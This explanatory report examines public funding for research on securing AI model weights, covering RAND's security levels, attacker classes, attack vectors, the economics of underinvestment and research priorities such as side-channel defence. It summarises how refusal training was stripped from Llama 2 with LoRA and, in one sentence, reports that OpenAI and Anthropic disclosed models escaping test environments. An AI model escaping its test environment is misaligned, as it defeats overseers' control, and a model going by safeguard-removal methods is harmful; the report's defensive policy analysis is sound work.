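# Public funding for research and development on securing AI model weights

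## What are model weights, who might steal them, and how is their security graded?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model has many billions of them, and together they determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish theirs, so those weights no longer need protection from theft. Well-known security practices, applied thoroughly, can stop most criminals from stealing secret weights. Stopping the best-resourced intelligence services may require hardware and software that nobody sells yet, which is why public funding for research and development is discussed.

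### Why a copy is enough

Training is the expensive part of producing a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organisation RAND that supplies most of this field's vocabulary, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The developers also had to collect the data and work out the algorithms. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this, but still needs the architecture, meaning the plan of how the numbers connect, and computing power to run the model. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and put the cost of computing at under half a cent per 750 words or so.

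Stealing a model's weights also lets the thief avoid most of its safeguards. Input and output filters run on the developer's servers, as does the monitoring that lets the developer close an abuser's account, so none of these are stolen with the weights. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but whoever holds the weights can train the refusals out. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes an early demonstration in which researchers rented a single GPU for about $200 and completely bypassed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2. They used LoRA, a method that needs little computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Llama 2 is old and small by today's standards, so this price doesn't indicate what it would cost to do the same to a current frontier model.

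According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists, developers still face fundamental limits in safeguarding a model whose weights other people hold. Developers can partly address this by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Copies of the model then have the same protection, but developers make mistakes when sorting the data and find it hard to do at scale.

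A developer can encrypt model weights in storage and while they travel between data centres, but protecting them in use is harder. To produce output, chips must multiply the input by the weights, and ordinary chips do this with unencrypted numbers. The server therefore decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that do this arithmetic). For a popular product, the weights stay there in readable form around the clock, in every data centre that serves it. RAND recommends encrypted storage at its lowest security level, encryption in transit at the second, and protection of weights in use only at the fourth, through confidential computing, which runs a workload in a hardware-isolated area.

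Frontier model weights are slightly easier to protect because they take up terabytes. Sending a two-terabyte file over a link capped at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days. RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some considered them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming legitimate use.

Model weights are large files, but a valuable technique for building a model can leak in a short conversation, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computation. Securing weights therefore preserves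 a developer's lead only for a limited time, and a thief who gets the techniques can shorten that time.

### Who might try

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that can withstand attackers of that class. The last column of the table below gives one example per level.

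| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | An attempt that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist fires a published exploit at thousands of random addresses |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker sends phishing mail to several AI firms and moves on if nobody bites |
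| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | A disgruntled researcher with a valid login tries to copy the weights to a drive |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | An intelligence agency gets in through a supplier's software update |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A major power combines a recruited employee, altered hardware and interception of radio emissions against one data centre |

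The steps between levels are uneven. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, and its attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 operations are reserved for the few targets a state cares about most. A company with valuable weights should therefore treat OC4 attacks as routine, but it can only guess whether a state would mount an OC5 operation against it.

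The budgets also understate what states can do, because a state reuses flaws, implants and infrastructure that it paid for years ago. Attacking one more target can therefore cost far less than building the capability did.

The definition of SL5, the top level, is more cautious than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers its level covers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for that level, also describes a posture that could plausibly stop such operations. Neither wording guarantees that a system would withstand a billion-dollar effort.

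### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, to work out which attacks a defender has to stop. The resulting report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 attack vectors in nine groups. RAND looked for a real attack of each kind on any digital system and found one for the vast majority. The experts then estimated how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (above 80 per cent). The table shows one vector from each group, with the report's scores.

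| Group | Vectors | Example | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw (a "zero-day") | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into giving up access | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | A backdoor planted in a security product | 1 | 2 |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | A second, less protected copy of the weights | 3 | 5 |
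| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | A prompt that makes the server execute code | 4 | 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | A side channel: reading secrets from unintended signals such as radio emissions | 1 | 3 |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into protected hardware | 1 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampered code in a library that the company uses | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 4 | 5 |

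These scores assume that the victim has roughly SL1 defences, plus the specific defence in question when the attack consists of breaking one. Success means completing one useful step towards the weights, which can fall far short of stealing them. The scores vary widely by attacker. Top-priority state operations get the highest score on 20 of the 38 vectors, criminal gangs and insiders on only two, and the two weakest classes on none.

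Nine attack vectors score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 but higher for states (RAND's text gives the total as eight, but its table lists nine). They include side channels, planted backdoors, penetration of hardware security, and getting an agent hired. Most firms worry only about criminals and so can ignore all nine, which is one reason defences against these attacks are less mature.

RAND describes the estimates as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, and most of the experts scored only a minority of the attack vectors. They agreed more about weaker attackers than stronger ones, and side channels were among the most disputed items. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the attackers who would justify a research programme. RAND suspects that the estimates understate what these attackers can do, because states keep their best methods secret, sometimes for decades.

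### What money can buy, and what needs research

Many of the security levels' requirements call for spending and discipline. SL1 and SL2 include measures such as multifactor authentication, prompt software updates, guarded data centres and a short list of places where copies of the weights may exist. SL3 adds protection against insiders. Few people may access the weights, and only through narrow software interfaces that make copying hard. A well-funded outside team also attacks the system to find vulnerabilities.

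RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, sets out 262 controls for reaching that level. The researchers adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND's goal was for a company to be able to introduce them step by step within 6 to 12 months. Doing so would take staff time and cause some inconvenience, but existing measures would be enough.

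Starting at SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and recommends that hardware enforce the security rules. It also recommends confidential computing, which its experts overwhelmingly saw as the next strategic step. In mid-2024, RAND judged confidential computing feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

Some of the problems that remain at SL5 require research. The benchmark calls for a completely isolated network for stored weights, noise or delays that mask side-channel signals, mathematical proof that key hardware components behave as specified, and eight independent layers of security where SL3 has two. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", even though the team had left out any measure that depended on novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. RAND called for more R&D so that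 companies could run production models at this level. In particular, it recommended developing a device like a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which organisations keep cryptographic keys, with an interface built for machine learning.

RAND itself has since complicated that verdict in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models and states that proven technologies suffice to build them today. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. Such centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The components exist today, but nobody has yet shown that the complete system works, and RAND recommends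 starting on detailed design and prototyping.

Together, the two RAND positions make the research gap narrower and clearer. An organisation can probably get near SL5 with existing parts if it accepts a rigid, half-isolated system. That isn't possible for a company that serves millions of users, changes its software constantly and wants its engineers to be productive, so Thiergart and colleagues ask for standards that allow updates and preserve productivity.

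Engineers rate the maturity of such a technology using technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 (the basic principle has been observed) to 9 (the finished system has been proven in operation). A component that works in a laboratory is at about TRL 4, and a data centre operator wants to buy at TRL 8 or 9.

A more basic dispute is whether SL5, the highest level, makes sense at all. Some of RAND's interviewees held that the SL3 measures would secure a system against every attacker, which would make research for SL5 largely unnecessary. Others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation, which would make that research futile. RAND's middle position is more plausible than either, because its table shows states succeeding by routes that SL3 barely covers, and because extra barriers at least make an attack harder. But this position rests on judgement, since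 nobody runs public tests against real OC5 operations.

### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing model weights, and none appears to have become public since. RAND counts one certain and one arguable case of a leak that permanently released a leading model of the day: Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and a Mistral model, whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. In both cases, people outside the company already had copies with the developer's permission, so the leaks are evidence of careless sharing more than of break-ins.

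Other incidents came close, but no one has reported that the intruders reached the weights. In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details about the design of the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) recounts that OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, which learned of the breach from the press a year later.

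In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 technology firms because of its hacking abilities. They used the credentials of someone at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they combined these with details from a breach at another company to find the model. Anthropic saw no sign that its own systems were affected. The forum members could use the model but, on the public evidence, did not have a copy of its weights. A company can end that kind of access by disabling the stolen login, which would not stop someone who had copied the weights.

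The lack of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments, the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED noted that developers are not required to disclose such events publicly and that silence from other developers proves little. California's law SB 53 has rules on incident reporting, but reports to the authorities need not be made public. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also lists severe breaches at organisations with far more practice at keeping secrets, including US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft.

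Developers say little about which security level they have reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some commit to stopping cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3. Others make no public commitment about which attackers they can keep out. As of 2025, their safety frameworks mostly tied stronger security to future capabilities. OpenAI's required security controls once a model reached "High" capability and a halt to development at "Critical" until stricter controls were in place. Anthropic's had a security standard for its third safety level but had not yet defined the levels above it. Google's listed security levels 2, 3 and 4 as targets for models of increasing capability, not as levels it had reached. There are no standardised external audits of these promises, so outsiders have to rely on a company's own account of whether it is at SL2 or SL3.

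## Why would companies not pay for enough of this research themselves?

AI developers already have good reason to guard their weights, which cost a great deal to make. The case for public money depends on the claim that developers will still spend less on this research than would be best for everybody. Economists have three explanations for such a shortfall: part of the harm from a theft may fall on other people (an externality), rivals may not match a developer's spending (a race), and competitors may use the research results for free (a spillover).

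Only the spillover argument is specifically about research. Externalities and races explain why companies might protect their systems too little, and a government could respond to both with rules or liability, without funding research.

### Harm that falls on others

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on weights, makes the externality argument briefly in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), a proposal for a national programme. He accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but argues that they bear only a fraction of the potential harm when someone compromises their systems. In his example, a foreign state plants backdoors in an American model for use in a war, and the company's profits don't change as long as there is peace.

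That example is about sabotage, but theft can work the same way. Suppose an intelligence service steals a model and uses it to look for flaws in another country's power grid. The service has no reason to sell the model or reveal the theft, so the developer might not lose any customers. The utility and the people it supplies bear the losses. They would struggle to recover them in court, because they would have to trace the attack to the stolen model, and because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

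How much harm falls on others depends on the thief. A commercial rival that steals weights takes customers from the developer, so the developer bears most of the loss. A state that steals them for espionage or weapons work mostly hurts other people. The externality is therefore largest for OC4 and OC5 attackers, who are also the ones existing products are least able to stop.

Nevo cites what companies had promised by 2025 as evidence that they underinvest. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2, a level too low to stop crime syndicates or insiders, for models that could give a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". He writes that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These promises fit the externality argument but don't prove it. A company might also promise little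 because it thinks the danger is remote, or because it doesn't want to commit to technology it can't yet buy.

Economic theory doesn't always predict that companies will spend too little on security. If a state wants any one of four similar models, it will probably target the one with the weakest protection. Each developer then has a reason to be better protected than the others, and together they could overspend. But much of that spending would only change which company the state steals from, which would do little to help people harmed by the use of the stolen model.

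### Rivals who do not match the spending

Nevo also argues that an American developer puts itself at a competitive disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and the other leading American developers don't. Strong security costs money and can slow down researchers who are used to moving models and data around freely.

A game with made-up payoffs shows how this can stop companies from buying security that they all want. Strong security is worth 3 to each of two developers and costs each of them 2. If only one buys it, that developer also loses customers worth 2 to its faster rival. If both buy, each gains 1. If only one buys, it loses 1 and its rival gains 2. Each is better off not buying, whatever the other does, so neither buys and both gain nothing.

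This is a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies the same idea to the race to build AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. It concludes that incentives will favour faster development until the racers have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. The paper warns that its model leaves out much of the real race, and the model covers the speed of development, not security budgets. The economist Charles Jones describes similar reasoning inside the companies (Stanford GSB, 2026), where a lab stays in the race because it assumes the race will go on without it and believes it may be safer than the others.

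Rivals' weak security can also discourage a company from paying for this research, even if it doesn't care about its market share. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites earlier work on critical infrastructure which found that organisations may choose not to protect themselves because they know others' failures can harm them anyway. An AI developer that wants to keep dangerous capabilities away from a hostile state faces this problem if a competitor with a similar model guards its weights poorly.

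A requirement that applied to every developer would address the race more directly than research grants would, but research can still help by making security cheaper. In the game above, once the price of strong security falls below 1, each developer gains by buying it even if its rival doesn't. The race argument is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of how much business a developer loses through strong security, and some customers may prefer a supplier that has it.

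### Results that competitors can use for free

Research and development often benefits people outside the organisation that paid for it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses this as an argument for federal AI research in its *Innovation Lightbulb*. A company weighs the cost of a project against what the company itself will earn. It has no reason to count what its competitors will earn, so it turns down some projects that would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole.

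Protection mostly benefits whoever buys it. A guard at one company's data centre does little for the company next door. But if a team finds a way to hide the radio emissions of an accelerator, every operator of such chips could use the method, and each additional user costs the inventor nothing. These spillovers are a reason to fund research in particular. They would hold back research even if every theft harmed only the developer whose weights were stolen and no developer feared its rivals.

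Security research is also hard to keep private. Outside experts need to attack a design before anyone has good reason to trust it, and to do that they need to know how it works. When a university team publishes a new attack on a chip, all the chip's users learn about the weakness, including those who paid for none of the work.

Spillovers are larger for some kinds of research than for others. A chipmaker can patent a tamper-resistant package, build it into its products and charge for it, so it recovers at least part of the cost. But nobody can charge much for a published attack, a test method or a mathematical proof that a common component behaves as specified. The case for public funding is clearest for such work, and weaker for the final engineering of a product with paying customers.

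*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. One theme that emerged was public investment in security measures "that individual companies cannot justify commercially". Among the ten most important priorities, confidential computing came fourth, partnerships between government and companies sixth, and a secure weight module eighth. The module would be a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights, computes with them inside and lets only permitted outputs leave.

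In the ranking by cost-effectiveness, however, the top six places went to cheaper work such as an online resource hub, specifications for red-teaming (hiring experts to attack a system in order to test it) and plans for responding to incidents. So the participants thought protective hardware was important, but not the best use of additional money. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and governments, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit if the paper's recommendations were adopted. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with that in mind.

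### How large is the shortfall in protection?

Gordon and Loeb (2002) created a standard model of how much a company should spend on security. It has three inputs: the loss *L* that a breach would cause, the probability *v* of a breach if the company spends nothing more, and a formula for how that probability falls as spending *z* rises. Each additional dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before, so the company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

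One formula that fits the model gives the probability of a breach as *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how effective the spending is. The company wants to keep the sum of its spending and its expected loss as low as possible:

*z* + *L* × *v*/(*az* + 1)

This sum is lowest when *az* + 1 equals the square root of *vaL*. The best amount to spend is therefore

*z* = (√(*vaL*) − 1)/*a*

Suppose that a developer faces a 10 per cent chance of theft (*v* = 0.1) and that *a* is 1 per $100 million, so the first extra $100 million halves the risk. Suppose also that a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and society, including the developer, $100 billion. These inputs are illustrative.

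| Whose loss counts | Loss from a theft | Best spending | Remaining risk | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | $10 billion | $216 million | 3.2 per cent | $532 million |
| Everyone's | $100 billion | $900 million | 1 per cent | $1.9 billion |

A developer that considers only its own losses spends $216 million, which leaves society with an expected loss of about $3.2 billion. Spending another $684 million would reduce that loss to $1 billion, saving society about three times the extra amount spent. But the developer's own expected loss would fall by only $216 million, so it has no reason to spend the money.

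Counting the harm to others makes the loss ten times as large, but the best level of spending only about four times as large, because each additional dollar prevents less loss. Externalities therefore justify more spending, but only up to a limit. For the families of formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best level never exceeds about 37 per cent of the loss expected with no spending. A University of Maryland report, *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), includes a later version of the model that adds externalities. Applied to everyone's losses in the example, the 37 per cent limit is $3.7 billion, far more than $900 million, the best level under this particular formula.

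Gordon and Loeb also found that a company shouldn't always concentrate on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it may be inordinately expensive. A developer facing an OC5 operation may well be in that position. If the available defences barely reduce the risk, the company can sensibly accept it and spend its money on stopping criminals.

The Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb taught, reported that tests in several settings had at least partially confirmed the model. The basic model is less reliable for state attackers because it treats the threat as fixed, while they can respond to a new defence by trying another route. Nobody knows the right value of *a* for an OC5 attack, either. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 review of the model, demonstrates it with a hypothetical example. The calculation is useful for seeing how the quantities depend on one another,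 but not for setting a budget.

### What changes when the money goes to research?

Gordon and Loeb's model covers protection but not research. A simple way to add research is to assume that it makes protection more effective, which means a higher *a*. Suppose a research project doubles *a*, so that every dollar of protection does twice as much as before.

The developer in the example would then spend $174 million instead of $216 million, and its risk would fall from 3.2 to 2.2 per cent. Its spending and expected loss together would drop by about $135 million, which is the most it would pay for the research. If the project cost $300 million, the developer would turn it down.

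Suppose five such developers can all use the result. Together they gain about $676 million, more than twice the project's price, but none of them would fund it alone. This spillover argument doesn't depend on any harm to outsiders. When that harm is included, the project is worth about $970 million to society with just one developer, even if that developer still chooses its protection selfishly.

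Adding up the harm to outsiders across all five developers would overstate the benefit, since a state that has stolen one leading model gains much less from stealing a second. The example also assumes that the project works and that companies use the result. If the project fails, or produces a secure chip that nobody buys, *a* does not change.

### A $10 billion break-even test

RAND's study *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment* considers a much larger sum, a $10 billion national investment in the trustworthiness, safety and security of AI. The public discussion site Society Speaks (2026) describes the method as a break-even analysis across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

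A break-even analysis calculates how much the research would have to achieve to be worth its cost, which doesn't require a forecast of what it will achieve. Readers can then judge whether the research is likely to achieve that much. If an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, for instance, a $10 billion programme breaks even by making the disaster one percentage point less likely, or ten points less likely if the disaster would cost $100 billion.

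The second case uses the same social loss as the theft example above, where the whole risk was 10 per cent. With those figures, a $10 billion programme would have to eliminate the risk completely to break even, so preventing weight theft from one developer could not justify the full sum. Other benefits would have to make up the difference, such as more reliable systems, fewer accidents or better protection for several developers over many years.

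RAND's study covers trustworthy AI as a whole, and protecting weights is only one part of that. Even with a strong case for spending $10 billion on trustworthy AI, we wouldn't know how much of it should go to, say, tamper-resistant chips. A grant programme could pass the test because of its work on accidents even if its work on weights was a waste.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives far higher figures, but the same caution applies. In most of the scenarios it considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion a year. The paper covers catastrophic risk from AI in general, and its answer depends on how effective the spending is. Securing weights would deserve a share of such a budget only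 to the extent that it reduced that risk.

### Could the developers simply pay?

Leading developers now have revenues of tens of billions of dollars a year. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, cites an estimate that American firms invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024 (CNAS 2025). An industry of that size could easily afford the $300 million project in the example. If the government pays for work that companies would have done anyway, it frees up their money and adds little research, which economists call crowding out. If half of a $300 million programme replaced private spending, the programme would add only $150 million of new work.

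CNAS itself replies that some kinds of research will stay underfunded as long as commercial incentives alone decide what gets funded, however much private capital there is. The example supports that reply. The five developers turn the project down because it is worth only $135 million to each of them, not because they are short of money. More wealth wouldn't change that decision unless it also increased the amount they would lose from a theft.

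They could, however, split the cost. At $60 million each, all five would gain more than they spent. But each would gain even more if the other four paid and it used the results for free. Competition law may also make rivals wary of working together. Jackson cites infrastructure research that recommends business coalitions for problems of this kind, and he lists antitrust protection for joint efforts as a policy option. Where a coalition is realistic, a government may achieve more by organising it, or by contributing a minority share of the money, than by funding the whole project.

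Governments could also make the whole industry pay, with no option to opt out. Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs to fund safety research, and the same approach could work for security. So even if the research needs collective funding, the money could come from the industry instead of general taxpayers.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that public research money need not displace private money. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants more federal spending on AI assurance, says that funding from the US National Institutes of Health increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. Biotechnology is an imperfect comparison because it has many firms and strong patents, whereas a few large companies dominate frontier AI and its chips. Those companies are more likely to have done a given piece of work themselves without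 public funding.

Companies also can't pay for technology that the government won't release. Nevo notes that the US government has kept some of its own anti-tamper technology from industry because it is sensitive. The crowding-out objection is therefore more convincing for improvements that a company could soon sell or use itself than for attack research, shared test facilities and technology that is many years from the market. The choice between grants and promises to buy a finished product matters here as well, since a purchase commitment costs the public little if no product appears.

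### Do stolen weights lose their value too quickly?

Open-weight models, whose weights are published, trail the best closed models by months, whereas the lag in some military technology is decades. A state that can't steal a closed model could wait and legally download something similar. On this view, expensive protection only delays the state's access to a similar model.

The objection is right about what theft changes. If an equally capable model will be free to download in six months, a thief gains six months of use, and only the harm done in that time should be attributed to the theft. Counting all the harm anyone might ever do with such a model would overstate the benefit of protecting it.

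A six-month head start can still matter a great deal, because software companies need time to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and a state that secretly holds the model can use those flaws first. A thief may also take a model before its developer releases it, which makes the head start longer. And a state that has found a way into a company can come back for each new model, keeping up with the newest models for as long as its access lasts, while anyone relying on published models stays behind.

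In the example, if a short lag reduced the social loss from $100 billion to $20 billion, the best spending on protection would fall from $900 million to about $347 million, which still exceeds the $216 million that the developer chose for its own benefit. If the loss were below $1 billion, the best extra spending would be zero. Whether the objection defeats the case for protection therefore depends on how much damage a thief could do during the lead, and there is no good public estimate of that.

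Research should also be judged by how far published models will trail closed ones when its results come into use, rather than by the present lag. A chip project that starts now may take years to reach data centres. The lag at that point will depend partly on whether companies continue to publish their strongest models, so a long project risks finishing after the gap has lost its value.

### Can thieves go around the weights?

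A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without touching its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The list of attacks that Nevo reproduces from RAND's 2024 report includes both distillation and model extraction, which tries to reconstruct a model from its responses. Secure hardware doesn't protect against either if the questions look like an ordinary customer's, because it has to let the model answer customers.

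Distillation has limits that theft doesn't. The attacker has to pay for training and usually ends up with an imperfect imitation. The developer can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. An attacker also can't distill a model they have no way to query, so weight security is worth more for models that a developer keeps internal or shares with only a few customers than for models anyone can use.

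Stolen research ideas are a more serious problem for the case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to attack what they call algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so securing a single file can't protect them. The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each employee learns only what the job requires and few people see a complete technique.

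One proposal sets out five levels of protection for insights, modelled on the levels for weights. The lowest two mostly extend ordinary corporate security. The third adds formal classification of secrets, controls on insiders and separated networks. At the highest two, a company might need isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could require years of preparation and government support. They would also disrupt the open discussion that researchers rely on, which gives companies a strong reason to avoid them.

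A thief who has only the ideas still has to train a model, so guarding weights has some value even when ideas leak, particularly against a state that is short of computing power. If there is an even chance that the state will get an equally good model another way, the loss that weight security can prevent falls by half, and the best level of spending for society in the example falls from $900 million to about $607 million.

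This also affects what a research programme should fund. Isolated facilities, vetted suppliers and better checks on insiders can protect both weights and ideas. A chip that never reveals the weights it computes with protects only the weights, so its value depends more on how well the developer keeps its other secrets.

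## Which security problems still need research?

The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues rated confidential computing and the secure weight module among the most important projects, but neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness. A funder who read only one of these rankings would put either a lot of money into protective hardware or none, depending on which ranking it was. Much of the difference between the rankings comes from how the team calculated its scores.

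### How the experts ranked the field

The team began with five interviews and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then met for a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, counting organisational difficulty as well as money, and two researchers counted the efforts already under way. A formula combined the results:

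cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The 1 stands for the new project. The formula gives every effort, old or new, an equal share of the credit, so a project in a crowded field scores low.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Online hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | 0.17 |
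| Secure weight module | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Formal verification | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |

Confidential computing scored almost five times as high as the resource hub for importance, but the hub was roughly a hundred times as cost-effective. The published scores don't show separately how much effort a project needs and how many others are already working on it. Crowding probably lowered confidential computing's score, because large chipmakers and cloud providers already sell versions of it. Nobody sells a secure weight module, so its low score is more likely due to difficulty.

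In a crowded field, public money is best spent on work that the companies leave out, such as defences against physical attack. A small grant will achieve little on a difficult project, but a large programme may still be worthwhile. A funder with $1 million could sensibly start with the resource hub, but one with $100 million would soon run out of such projects, since a second hub adds little to the first.

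The rankings are also fragile. Before averaging, the team converted the importance ratings to a steeper scale, on which a 5 counts as 100, a 4 as 10 and a 3 as 1. Confidential computing's average of 42.73 would result if four of eleven raters gave it a 5 and the other seven gave it a 4. If one of those four had given it a 4 instead, its average would have been 34.5 and it would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small and recruited partly through professional networks, and that the steep scale may amplify extreme ratings.

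The three authors from Irregular have a commercial interest in the results, and so does another author, who co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. According to the paper, its recommendations on agents and formal verification could expand the market for such tools. The red-teaming and security assessments that Irregular sells also rank well for cost-effectiveness. These interests are a reason for more caution about the cheap projects than about protective hardware, which neither company is described as selling.

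The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, produced a second list with input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* focuses on weaknesses that are specific to AI hardware, that require a state's resources to exploit, and that several vendors share responsibility for defending against. It names three neglected kinds of attack: side channels, tampering in the hardware supply chain, and moving weights out of a data centre. IAPS wants governments to fund research on all three and suggests that DARPA, the US defence research agency, create two programme manager posts, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain.

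The two lists overlap, but Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote both, and three of Brass-Gershovich's co-authors on the priorities study contributed to the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

### Signals that leak from the hardware

A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. An attacker with a suitable sensor can record these signals, known as side channels, and try to work out the numbers. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, covers power use, radio emissions, timing, memory access patterns, and how GPUs switch between tasks. The researchers conclude that GPUs remain vulnerable despite their existing hardware and software protections.

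Published attacks are still far from stealing a frontier model. In *Kraken* (2026), researchers detected leakage from a consumer GPU running a language model without placing the sensor right beside the chip. They believe they were the first to do so. They accept that a model with billions of weights is hard to extract, but note that an attacker may need only some of them. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) targets users' prompts and the model's output rather than its weights, on devices outside data centres.

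Encryption keys are a more realistic target in a data centre than the weights themselves. A side channel that leaks one bit per second would expose a 256-bit key in just over four minutes but would take about 250,000 years to expose a terabyte of weights. An attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then use the key to decrypt it. A defence that makes it impractical to read the weights directly may therefore still be too weak to protect the key.

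Governments have long shielded rooms and equipment that handle classified information. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks for systems that use the most sensitive weights, but do not specify how much the shielding must weaken emitted signals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), which compares widely used security standards with the needs of AI training, found that outside classified settings, data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions.

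Shielding is also harder to add later. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines that problem in the context of international agreements on AI. Inspectors might enforce such agreements by placing taps on network cables. The taps would work only if nearly all communication passed through them, so inspectors would also need to close off side channels. A developer protecting its own weights has an easier task because it can choose the building and its equipment.

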